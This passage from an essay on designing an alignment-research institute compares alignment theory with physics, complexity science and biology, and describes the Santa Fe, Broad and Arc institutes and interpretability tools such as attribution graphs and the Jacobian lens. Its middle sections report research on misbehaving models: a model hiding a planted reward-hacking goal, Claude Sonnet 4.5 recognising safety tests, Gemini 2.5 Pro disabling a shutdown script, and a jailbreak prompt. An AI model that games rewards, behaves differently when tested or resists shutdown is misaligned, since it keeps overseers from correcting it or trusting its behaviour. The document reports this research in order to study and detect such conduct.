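If large models also split the world into parts, researchers could study those parts one at a time, which would weaken the argument that a network is too entangled to take apart. Shai and colleagues suggest that this splitting might also help explain why fine-tuning on one behaviour can change others, as in the insecure-code experiment, but they did not test the idea.

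Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved to real language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open-weight models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 artificial processes. They had designed most of these processes for the study, so the sequences were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The models learned to predict the letters as they processed the sequences, and the team could then recover the correct beliefs from the activations, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

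They also edited the activations to install a different belief, and the models' predictions changed to fit it. Installing an unrelated belief did not have this effect, so the models seem to use the representation. But the team chose processes the models could predict well, and results were weaker for the smallest model. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the belief itself rather than from the next-letter forecast it contains.

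There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes in a pretrained language model without artificial prompts. Only one of the candidate clusters passed both a prediction test and a test in which the researcher intervened on the activations.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) bring the method closer to the Prague group's subject. They trained transformers on the behaviour of two agents that respond to each other. The networks tracked each agent in a separate part of their activations. When they replaced a network's belief about one agent, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to the values expected from the theory, although some other processes were hard to steer this way.

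Two of their results should make complexity scientists cautious. They prove that any pair of linked sequences can be described as the behaviour of two interacting agents, so finding such a description does not show that agents are there. They also find that coarse-graining the behaviour can destroy the neat separation and force the network to use more dimensions. Leaving out detail does not always make a system simpler to predict, so a theorist working from the top down has to choose carefully what to ignore.

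None of this yet explains a model's goals, which would need further theory. A belief state summarises a predictor's information about the source of its data, whereas the most worrying behaviour seems to come from reinforcement learning. Computational mechanics could help a researcher see what information a model represents, including perhaps whether it has detected a test.

### Which science gets the credit

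Complexity scientists have a good claim to this work. James Crutchfield, who developed computational mechanics with colleagues from the late 1980s, was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute for several years. Two of the earlier works cited in the paper on the 2024 experiment were working papers there.

Physicists can also claim computational mechanics. Filan (2024), in episode 36 of his podcast on AI safety, calls it a subfield of physics. Paul Riechers, who founded the research organisation Simplex with Adam Shai, agrees in an interview with Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*. Riechers trained as a theoretical physicist and Shai as an experimental neuroscientist. A result based on computational mechanics therefore supports the comparisons with both physics and complexity science, so someone founding an institute can't use it to choose between them.

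How Simplex works may be more useful to a founder than its label. Both of Simplex's founders left academic careers. Riechers says they saw no place for a programme like theirs, and both emphasise how quickly they can move between theory and experiment. Their main supporter is the Astera Institute. Its job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, gives the institute's endowment as more than $3 billion and describes it as operating "outside the constraints of markets and academia".

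Their collaborators are scattered. The paper on language models has authors at two American universities and one author with no institution, and its funders include Astera, two philanthropic organisations and UK AISI. The models were small enough for a modest group to run. These researchers seem to need salaries, some computing power and regular contact with people elsewhere, which is close to what the Santa Fe Institute offers.

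### The Santa Fe Institute

Senior scientists, most of them from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, founded the institute nearby in 1984. They thought university departments kept apart people working on similar problems. One of the institute's first large projects was in economics. John Reed, the head of the bank Citicorp, had seen banks lose heavily on loans to developing countries and wanted better ways to think about the world economy. With Citicorp's money, the institute held a long workshop for economists and natural scientists in 1987. The programme that followed produced simulated stock markets in which traders with different rules of thumb created bubbles and crashes.

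The institute has no departments and no tenure. Between ten and twenty resident professors hold renewable fixed-term posts, and postdoctoral researchers stay for a few years. Around a hundred external professors keep their jobs at universities and other organisations, and come for visits and meetings. John Krakauer, one of the three writers on emergence, belongs to both the institute and Johns Hopkins University. The institute awards no degrees, although it runs a well-known summer school for graduate students, so it is a hybrid because of its external posts.

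Much of the institute's research starts in working groups, where perhaps one or two dozen people from different fields spend a few days on one question. A working group costs little, and nobody loses a job if it fails. If it goes well, its members can apply for grants and continue the work from their own universities. Physics institutes built around visitors work similarly, but they usually invite people with the same training.

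Private donors, foundations, government agencies and a network of member companies fund the Santa Fe Institute. The paper on emergence acknowledges support from two charitable foundations and a subcontract from Sandia National Laboratories. In the 2010s the institute's budget was roughly $10 million a year, more than the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics spends but far less than the Perimeter Institute. Santa Fe has no expensive laboratory to maintain, and other employers pay most of its external professors' salaries.

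An institute without departments would suit alignment theory because nobody knows which disciplines will matter. Fixed terms also make it harder for one school of thought to become entrenched. But external professorships, like visits to KITP, require a secure job elsewhere, which many alignment theorists lack.

### Horgan's criticism

In June 1995 the science journalist John Horgan published an article in *Scientific American*, "From Complexity to Perplexity", that still shapes the field's reputation. He reported that researchers could not agree on a definition of complexity, and that one of them had collected about 31. He also doubted that a simulation explains nature just by resembling it. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist, complained to him of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which people see that a computer model looks like something in biology or physics and assume they have understood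 it.

The sandpile was a good example. In 1987 the physicist Per Bak and two colleagues described a model in which grains fall one at a time and set off avalanches of every size. They proposed that earthquakes and many other systems behave the same way. Physicists at the University of Chicago did not find this pattern in experiments with real sand. In 1996 a group in Norway found it in piles of long-grained rice, but not in piles of rounder grains. The idea had become testable, but the experiments supported a much smaller claim than the original, that the pattern holds for some materials and not others.

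Defenders of the field also point to quantitative laws. Larger animals use less energy for their weight, and in many data sets energy use rises roughly as mass to the power of three quarters. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another would then use 1,000 times as much energy, compared with about 460 times as much if energy use followed surface area. In 1997 Geoffrey West, a physicist who later led the Santa Fe Institute, and two ecologists derived the three-quarters exponent from the geometry of branching blood vessels. Biologists still dispute both the exponent and the explanation, but they can test them by measuring animals.

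Melanie Mitchell gave a more patient reply in her 2009 book, *Complexity: A Guided Tour*. She compared the field to the study of heat before Sadi Carnot, whose work on steam engines in the 1820s supplied some of the concepts that became thermodynamics. Scientists studying heat had useful results before they had good definitions. The comparison may turn out to be right, but it doesn't help a reviewer much, because a field that will never develop such concepts looks the same at this stage.

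Horgan's criticism applies strongly to the general arguments about AI. Comparing a language model to the weather or an ant colony doesn't predict anything about the model. The criticism applies much less to computational mechanics, whose theorists calculated a shape in advance and could have failed to find it. An institute like Santa Fe could protect itself by asking every working group that borrows a model to name a measurement that would count against it. It could also include in each group someone who knows the system the model will be applied to, because mixed groups are most at risk when no member can check both halves of an analogy.

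### Iliad

Alignment theorists already have an organisation that does part of this. Iliad, which ran the agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon, describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It has held larger conferences since 2024. It scheduled a three-week course in August 2026 to follow that year's conference, and planned three four-week courses for the autumn. A three-month mentored fellowship in London ran alongside them, and fellows could attend the lectures.

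| | Santa Fe Institute | Iliad |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Complex systems of any kind | Mathematics for AI alignment |
| First activity | 1984 | 2024 |
| Usual way in | Invitation to a working group, or an appointment | Application to a course, conference or fellowship |
| Longer stays | Years, for resident professors and postdocs | Three months, for fellows |
| Lasting tie for people employed elsewhere | External professorship | None of comparable standing |

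Iliad selects applicants for its courses and fellowship by their estimated mathematical strength. This makes it somewhat easier to judge candidates in a field without shared standards, but it also makes Iliad narrower than Santa Fe. An economist who understood how institutions drift, or a biologist with good judgment about experiments, might not get in, although answering the Prague group's questions requires people like them.

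The two organisations also recruit people at different career stages. Santa Fe attracts established scientists who already have a field and a salary, and gives them a reason to talk to each other. Iliad takes people who are often new to alignment and teaches them enough to begin, but they still have to find a job when their three-month fellowship ends.

Iliad or a new institute could also cheaply offer external appointments to mathematicians who already have university posts. These mathematicians could supervise former fellows as doctoral students and return each year for a working group, with the institute paying for their visits. The arrangement would be limited by how many universities accept alignment as a thesis subject, which a founder could find out by writing to thirty departments before renting a building.

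## The case for tool-driven biology, and the Broad and Arc institutes

KITP and the Santa Fe Institute are cheap to run because their visitors need little more than a desk and people to talk to. But what most biologists can discover depends on what they can measure, so their institutes spend heavily on machines and on the engineers who improve them. People who compare alignment theory to biology think it needs the same kind of spending, because nobody can yet see clearly what happens inside a trained network.

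### Science led by concepts and science led by tools

Thomas Kuhn described scientific revolutions mainly as changes in concepts. In his 1997 book *Imagined Worlds*, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven revolutions of this kind in the past 500 years, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and quantum mechanics, and about twenty that came from new tools. His examples of tool-driven revolutions were Galileo's use of the telescope and the use of X-rays to find the structure of large biological molecules. *Microwaves, Magnetism and Machine Grease*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, makes the same case for nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists use to study molecules.

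Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* reports that Dyson later called tool-driven revolutions "Galisonian", after the Harvard historian Peter Galison. In *Image and Logic*, also from 1997, Galison showed that builders of particle detectors had their own traditions, which could continue while theories changed. Some photographed single collisions, hoping for one picture clear enough to persuade everyone, while others built electronic counters and relied on statistics from thousands of events.

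DNA sequencing is a good example of a tool that changed a science. Frederick Sanger's 1977 method copies a strand of DNA many times and adds a few altered letters, which stop the copying wherever they join the chain. If the full copy would begin GATC, the process leaves the fragments G, GA, GAT and GATC. A researcher sorts them by length and reads the sequence from the last letter of each.

Sanger's method led to results that no theory had predicted, although it didn't depend on any new theory of heredity. Sequencing showed that the human genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, when many biologists had expected up to 100,000. According to US government estimates, the cost of sequencing one human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. Geneticists could then compare hundreds of thousands of people and look for small genetic differences linked to disease.

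### How often discoveries follow new methods

Dyson's count depended on his own judgement of what makes a revolution. Alexander Krauss has looked for more systematic evidence. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss 2025) traces the origins of more than 350 fields to the methods and tools that made them possible. His *Redefining the scientific method* finds that 23% of major discoveries made since 1900 involved no experiment. The feature all the major discoveries shared was the use of sophisticated methods or instruments.

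Krauss's result may hold in every case partly because the definition of a tool is broad. If nearly a quarter of the discoveries involved no experiment, some of the "methods" behind them were presumably mathematical, and Einstein's use of geometry would then count as tool-driven science. Krauss also starts from successful discoveries. Estimating how often a new instrument leads to a discovery would require counting the instruments that led to none as well.

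In one count of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011, 63 were credited to methods and 14 to theory. The split was 21 to 2 in medicine but only 20 to 8 in physics. About 18 of the 63 were for work that used an existing method, so the count partly measures how much laureates relied on experiments.

Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a machine learning classifier to sort more than 3 million papers published between 1980 and 2019. The share whose main contribution was a new method doubled from about 20% to 40%. Growth accelerated sharply around 1990, as cheap computers reached laboratories, and occurred among both little-cited and famous papers. The classifier was more than 93% accurate, though it could still, for example, label a theoretical paper as a methods paper if it introduced a statistical model.

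This is good evidence that scientists now put much more of their effort into tools, but it doesn't show that the tools caused the discoveries. The rise also appeared in every discipline, not just biology, so a founder could conclude that any modern institute should take its instruments seriously, including one modelled on a physics institute.

### Why a trained network resembles an organism

The case for biology starts with how neural networks are made. Engineers write a short training procedure, and training produces the network's mechanisms. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, compares this with evolution, whose simple basic principles produce intricate organisms.

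They also compare their tools to the microscope, which first let scientists see cells. A feature would be the counterpart of a cell. They warn against taking the comparison too literally, because a cell is well defined and researchers are still working out what a feature is.

Interpretability has advanced largely through new tools. From 2023, many researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders helped researchers see which features were present, but not how they worked together. Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used in March 2025, trace the connections between features.

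### How an attribution graph works

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or had memorised a similar sentence.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers first replace the neurons with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce what they do using features that are easier to interpret. The transcoder in this study had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Some features responded to Texas, and others to the idea of a capital.

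The transcoder does not replace attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another. The researchers copy the original model's attention pattern for the prompt and hold it fixed. Wherever the transcoder fails to match the original, they add an error term that makes the totals correct but has no interpretation.

They then trace how features affect each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Once attention and the errors are fixed, an active feature contributes to a later one in proportion to its own strength:

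contribution = activation × connection weight

Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes saying "Austin" (these numbers are invented). The Texas feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the "Austin" feature. If a capital feature contributes 1.2 and the error term contributes −0.2, the total is 3, two thirds of which comes from the Texas feature. The researchers calculate such links for the whole prompt, remove the weak ones and group related features by hand.

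For the Dallas question, the graph showed both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore seems to combine reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

This graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then removed the Texas features and swapped in the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it had been using Texas as an intermediate step.

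Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which made it harder to fit their interpretation to the results. But their procedure holds some of the model fixed during an intervention, so part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual answer.

They say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even they explain only a small part of what the model was doing. When the method works, an experienced researcher can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within two hours, although testing takes longer.

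The graph can miss part of a mechanism, as it did for a trick prompt that got the model to begin answering a dangerous request before it stopped and refused. The graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence helped cause the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features with attention held fixed, the model mostly refused even more directly, but when they let attention change as well, it kept complying. An important part of the mechanism therefore lay in attention, outside the graph. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to include attention.

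In Galison's terms, an attribution graph is closer to a photograph of one collision than to a count of thousands. It can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often a model uses it. For example, the team found that the model often chose a line's rhyming word before writing the line. They saw this in about half the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or their transcoder had missed the plan.

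### Looking for a hidden goal

Alignment researchers would most like to use such an instrument to find a model's hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a model that another team had trained to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. That team had trained it on invented research describing the reward models' biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit even biases it had not been trained to exploit, and not to reveal this when asked.

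The team found a feature that represented these biases. It was active on all 100 short questions and statements when they were formatted as a chat, but on only one without the chat format. The goal seemed to have become part of the assistant role that the model plays.

They then suppressed this feature and several related ones. The model had tended to follow a poem with a verse about the poem itself, and the probability that it would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. When it was asked about law schools, the share of its answers that ended by telling the user to call the emergency services about crimes fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that ended by encouraging the user to vote fell from 56% to zero.

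By contrast, the model had practised recommending chocolate, and this tendency came mostly from ordinary cooking features, with only a weak contribution from the goal. This matters for safety because a developer who removed the habit might wrongly conclude that the goal had gone too.

But the search was easier than a real one because the team knew what goal the other researchers had planted and trained the transcoder partly on the invented texts about it. They warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

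### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a simpler instrument, the Jacobian lens. It lists words that a model's internal state makes the model more likely to output, now or later, even if it never outputs them.

A small change to the activations partway through a model changes the scores of all the words it might say. The size of the effect depends on the context. To find the general tendency, the researchers average over 1,000 prompts:

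J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the model's activations at layer ℓ, and h(final) is its activations at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much the last layer's activations change when those at layer ℓ change slightly. To read a particular h(ℓ), a researcher multiplies it by J(ℓ) and applies the model's usual final step, which turns activations into scores for words.

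The average matters because a word can score highly for reasons peculiar to one prompt. Suppose an activation pattern raises the score of "semicolon" by 3 in one context and 0 in two others, and raises the score of "bug" by 2.0, 1.6 and 1.8. The averages are 1.0 and 1.8, so the lens ranks "bug" first.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a program that contained a mistake, the lens showed that the model had detected it. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", suggesting that the model had recognised the test. Removing the representations of these words could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise hidden. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

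Some neuroscientists think that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace", where many processes in the brain can use it. Their work with the lens led Gurnee and colleagues to argue that the representations it finds play a similar role in a language model's reasoning, though they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic also published comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory.

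If the hypothesis is right, changing what a model would be ready to say should also change how it reasons silently. To test this, the team trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although nobody had trained it on those directly. When the team removed the new representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

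The lens works best for concepts that a single word or word fragment can express, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. But it is easy to apply to other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and the website Neuronpedia offers readings for several more. Outsiders can therefore check whether Anthropic's findings hold in other models, which is harder to do with a transcoder of 30 million features.

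### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about how to use instruments like these. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a network works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now looks for the simplest method that helps with a specific safety problem.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It improved how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, but couldn't tell how much accuracy was needed. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For instance, it expected classifiers based on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

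The team now recommends starting with a "proxy task", a measurable problem in a current model, used to stand in for the real safety goal. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on certain tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers found the direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

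Sometimes the team needs no special instrument. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its task first. When they told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. He thinks researchers are still making progress towards it, and that achieving it would make it much easier to find out what is really going on. His recent work includes training networks in which most connections are zero, which makes their circuits simpler to follow. Biologists similarly learned much of genetics from fruit flies, which are easier to study than people.

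A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

The pragmatic approach makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, but it works only if the proxy task is good. The team admits that a lie detector could do well on its tests by catching only models that state their intention to lie. The approach also suits companies that release models on short schedules. An institute with longer appointments would suit the ambitious work better, provided it did not spend eight years improving a metric that nobody could interpret.

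### Theory, or the data a theory needs

An attribution graph helps explain how a model produced one answer, but not why training gave the model those features or what different training would have produced. Alignment theory is meant to answer such questions, so most of these results are data for the theory.

The Jacobian lens went further because it led to a general claim and an experiment that could have contradicted it. This is theory, though it is closer to physiology than to mathematics. Theorists of training could also use an instrument to check their predictions. If learning mechanics predicted that a model would learn to please its grader before it learned to obey the user, interpretability researchers could look for the corresponding features at successive checkpoints.

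But biologists had better concepts when DNA sequencing arrived than interpretability researchers have now. Biologists had worked out the genetic code by 1966, eleven years before Sanger published his sequencing method. The code specifies how DNA letters translate into the building blocks of proteins, so someone who read a new sequence could work out what protein it might produce. Interpretability researchers have no such code, so they label features by looking at examples, and may label a feature "Texas" when it responds to Texas law.

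Finding a goal is harder still, because researchers haven't agreed on what a goal would look like inside a network. Agent foundations researchers might supply a definition. Without one, better tools may only produce more detailed results that people interpret differently. The transcoder's error term is another serious gap for ARC's purposes, because a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

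Interpretability therefore strongly resembles tool-driven biology, since its researchers need better instruments and already know how they would use them. The resemblance is weak for ARC and agent foundations, where researchers mainly lack definitions and proofs.

### The Broad Institute

The Broad Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, grew out of one of the main centres of the Human Genome Project, at the nearby Whitehead Institute. Its founders wanted to keep working at that scale. A project might need dozens of sequencing machines, chemists, programmers and samples from several hospitals, which no single professor could bring together.

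In 2003 the philanthropists Eli and Edythe Broad pledged $100 million for a joint institute of MIT, Harvard and Harvard's teaching hospitals. It opened the following year under the geneticist Eric Lander, initially as a ten-year experiment. The couple gave another $100 million in 2005 and pledged $400 million in 2008 as an endowment to make it permanent. The institute became a legally independent nonprofit in 2009.

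The universities gave the Broad credibility, professors and students from the start, and it became independent only after it had proved itself. The founder of an alignment institute could follow the same order by starting it inside a university, with a written agreement about when and how it may leave.

The Broad has a small core faculty with laboratories in its own buildings. A much larger group of associates, most of them professors at the partner universities and hospitals, keep their laboratories elsewhere. Both groups share the "platforms", teams of professional scientists who run and improve a technology. These include platforms for sequencing DNA, measuring proteins and switching genes off.

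These teams can also change direction quickly. In March 2020 the Broad converted a clinical sequencing laboratory into a coronavirus testing centre in about two weeks, and the centre later processed tens of millions of tests. A department whose machines belonged to separate professors would have struggled to do the same.

The Broad spends several hundred million dollars a year, dozens of times as much as KITP. Much of this money comes from government grants and contracts, which pay for large collections of genetic data that many other researchers use. Nobody yet pays for data about the insides of AI models on that scale, so an alignment institute could not expect to fund its platforms this way.

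### The Arc Institute

The Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California, is a newer and smaller version of the idea. The biochemist Silvana Konermann, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, founded it in 2021 to study complex diseases. Stanford University's *Stanford collaboration with Arc Institute aims to expand academic, research and funding* reports that donors would contribute more than $650 million. If spent evenly over eight years, that would be about $81 million a year.

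Arc Institute's partners are Stanford and the University of California's campuses at Berkeley and San Francisco. Arc said at its launch that its core investigators can hold tenured, tenure-track or adjunct posts at these universities, and that the universities' doctoral students can do their research in its laboratories. *From AI to Cancer, Arc Institute Supports Curiosity-Driven Science at UCSF* (Gadye, 2023) describes how Hani Goodarzi moved his laboratory to Palo Alto but kept his professorship in San Francisco. Three of his San Francisco colleagues kept their laboratories at the university and received $1 million each over five years.

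Core investigators at the Arc Institute have renewable eight-year appointments, longer than the five-year ones whose effects Azoulay and colleagues studied. According to its page *Arc's Scientific Community*, the institute guarantees each of them a budget, with no conditions on its use, for a laboratory of up to 18 people. Arc has grown more slowly than it planned. In 2023 it expected to have as many as 15 core investigators by 2025, but the page lists nine.

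The founders based their case for this freedom partly on Fast Grants, a programme they had run to fund research during the pandemic. Nearly 80% of recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend all their existing funding as they liked. This shows that researchers felt constrained, but not that they would have done better work otherwise.

| | Broad Institute | Arc Institute |
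|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2004 | 2021 |
| First gift or pledge | $100 million | More than $650 million |
| Legal form | Joint venture of universities, independent since 2009 | Independent from the start |
| University partners | MIT, Harvard | Stanford, Berkeley, San Francisco |
| Shared technology | Platforms | Five technology centres |
| Main source of money | Government grants, with large private gifts | Private donors |

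Arc Institute's five technology centres cover genome editing, the measurement of molecules in cells ("multi-omics"), cell models of disease, animal models of disease, and computation. According to Arc's *Technologies drive scientific progress*, a senior director leads each centre and builds a team of 10 to 20 scientists. The centres invent tools and also compare existing ones to find out which work best. At full size, the centres would employ 50 to 100 people and nine full laboratories would hold 162, so between a quarter and two fifths of the scientists would work mainly on methods.

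The Arc Institute is too young to judge by its effect on medicine, but one of its projects bears on alignment. Evo 2 is a model with up to 40 billion weights, trained on DNA, that Arc built with the chip company Nvidia and researchers at its partner universities. Arc released the model's weights, code and data in February 2025. Goodfire then examined Evo 2 and found features that matched known parts of genes. A hybrid institute with a wealthy partner can therefore train a large model and let everyone study it, although Evo 2 cannot hold a conversation or pursue a task.

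### Careers for engineers

University departments usually promote people for discoveries published under their own names. Someone who spends three years making another person's instrument more reliable may have little to show a tenure committee. Krauss and colleagues want universities to give the people who build methods more credit and their own career paths.

Engineers in university laboratories often leave for industry after their training, and the laboratories lose their expertise. Arc Institute's *The Arc Model* promises people in its technology centres long-term careers and pay competitive with biotechnology and technology companies. When it began hiring for the centres, the institute described the posts as permanent and fully funded.

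Stacey Gabriel built such a career at the Broad, where she ran the sequencing platform for many years without a conventional professor's laboratory. In the mid-2010s she topped Thomson Reuters' list of scientists with the most highly cited recent papers, because so many large genetic studies had depended on her team.

Interpretability needs people who build and maintain tools. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has 27 authors, who call the interactive display for exploring their graphs one of their most important contributions and found the raw graphs not very useful without it. A computer science department probably wouldn't give someone tenure for building a display, and no doctoral student should have to maintain one for ten years.

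An alignment institute could set up a similar centre, with perhaps a dozen engineers, to train and maintain transcoders for open-weight models and document the transcoders' faults. The National Deep Inference Fabric already provides remote access to the models, so the centre could concentrate on the transcoders. The centre's director would need the same standing as the institute's theorists, or the engineers would become a service department for the most senior professor.

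Pay would be a bigger problem than it is in biology. The engineers who can build these instruments can also work for AI companies, which pay much more than most biotechnology firms. The institute could offer secure jobs and freedom to publish, but it should expect to pay its best engineers more than its professors. University partners may find that hard to accept.

### Where the comparison with a sequencer fails

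Any laboratory with enough money can buy a DNA sequencer or pay another laboratory to use one. Nobody owns the human genome as a whole, and geneticists can usually find volunteers to give samples. But an interpretability researcher can build an excellent instrument and still be unable to use it on a closed frontier model.

The Broad solved a milder version of this problem by partnering with hospitals, which had the patients. AI companies would be harder to partner with because they have trade secrets to protect, whereas a hospital rarely loses business when researchers publish what they learned from its patients' DNA.

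A sequencer also works on any organism, from a bacterium to a person, which gave manufacturers a large market and a reason to make it cheaper. A transcoder works only on the model it was trained for, so researchers need a new one for each model. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after the model appeared, and Anthropic has released many models since. Even Google DeepMind's team found sophisticated internal methods expensive to use on its own company's best model. The Jacobian lens is more promising in this respect, because researchers need only a thousand prompts to adapt it to a new model.

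Instruments for AI models are also harder to check than those for biology. A geneticist can test a sequencer on DNA whose sequence she already knows, but nobody knows the true list of features in a language model, so researchers can't directly measure how many a transcoder has missed.

An institute could partly make up for this by producing its own reference samples. One team would train open models with hidden goals, and other teams would look for those goals with different instruments, without knowing what to expect. Interpretability researchers have already run such exercises, and theorists of computational mechanics can supply small networks whose hidden states they know exactly. Comparing instruments on these samples is the sort of unglamorous work that the Arc Institute created its technology centres to do, and an institute could do it without any company's permission. But goals that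 researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that form on their own, so an instrument that passed every such test could still miss the second kind.

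## Whether the resemblance settles the choice of institute

Within alignment theory, physics is a good guide to the study of training, biology to interpretability, and complexity science to the joint behaviour of many AI systems and people. But two sciences can be alike in many ways without needing the same kind of institute, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that a founder who concentrates on one of these parts should copy the matching institute.

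### What a resemblance adds

The best reason to copy an existing institute is that fields with the same bottleneck often need the same remedy. If long-term engineering posts help biologists, for example, they may help interpretability researchers too. An existing institute has also tested its rules together, which matters because rules depend on each other. KITP manages with five permanent members partly because a university employs them and other departments pay its visitors. A founder who invented her own rules might discover dependencies like this only after opening.

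In this argument, though, the bottleneck does the work. Let F stand for the features of a field that affect an institute, such as what is scarce, how researchers check results and how far they agree. Let R stand for the field's resemblance to another science. If

P(rule works | F and R) = P(rule works | F)

then somebody who already knows F learns nothing more from R. Statisticians say that F "screens off" R. A doctor who can see a fracture on an X-ray learns nothing more about it from noticing that the patient limps like someone else who had one.

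The equation holds only if F includes everything that matters, and a founder can't be sure that it does. A resemblance may reflect a feature she has left out. It can therefore suggest ideas, and questions to ask people who run such institutes, but it is a poor reason to adopt a rule whose purpose she can't explain.

Existing institutes also suggest that the right choice depends less on a field's subject than on what the field needs. KITP and the Perimeter Institute both serve theoretical physics, but only Perimeter has a large resident staff. The best-known institute for theoretical computer science works much like KITP.

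Alignment theorists also differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all. A strict three-year review would suit people who study training, but it might end an agent foundations researcher's work before anybody could judge it. An institute could give each group its own rules, but it would then be choosing rules to fit each group's needs instead of copying a science.

### Theoretical computer science and the Simons Institute

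The three-way choice between physics, complexity science and biology leaves out theoretical computer science, although alignment theorists draw on it heavily. Theoretical computer scientists study what computers can do and how much time and memory a task requires. UK AISI's Alignment Project, a grant programme, ordered its research priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography, and computational complexity theory, as the first two. At UK AISI's alignment conference, Nayebi (2025) described a search for barriers that would limit alignment methods even in the best case, so that engineers could design around them.

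Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years on leave at OpenAI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he calls recent progress in alignment "almost entirely empirical" and worries that methods with no theory behind them will fail against a much more capable system. He admits that he has no systematic programme, only a collection of problems where theoretical computer science might help.

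One of them comes from ARC's Paul Christiano. It concerns a network that reads 2n binary digits and outputs n numbers, where a catastrophe means that all n outputs are negative. With n = 10, there are 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million. If the weights are random and each output is independently negative half the time, one input in 2¹⁰ should cause a catastrophe, or about 1,000 in total. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none did.

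Under Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture, every such network has a short piece of evidence that would let a checker tell it from a random one with, say, 99% confidence, without trying every input, which is impossible for large n. Aaronson is sceptical because the pattern might hold for a reason too complicated to state briefly. But he values the question because either answer would reveal something about how much interpretability researchers can hope to find in a network's weights.

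Aaronson and a student, John Dunbar, have worked out which random networks the question makes sense for. In some networks, almost every input gives nearly the same output, so there is usually nothing to distinguish. Aaronson and Dunbar proved that when a network is exponentially wider than it is deep, its outputs for different inputs become unrelated only if its nonlinear step averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular step that replaces negative numbers with zero averages about 0.4, so it doesn't meet this condition unless the designer subtracts that average.

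Another problem, from ARC's Eric Neyman, is directly relevant to what an institute should store. Suppose theorists can easily calculate some property of a trained model from the whole record of its training, but not from the weights alone. Neyman asks whether a short digest of the record would work as well. Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. The training record is a very long number x, and the model is the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, the product of two primes.

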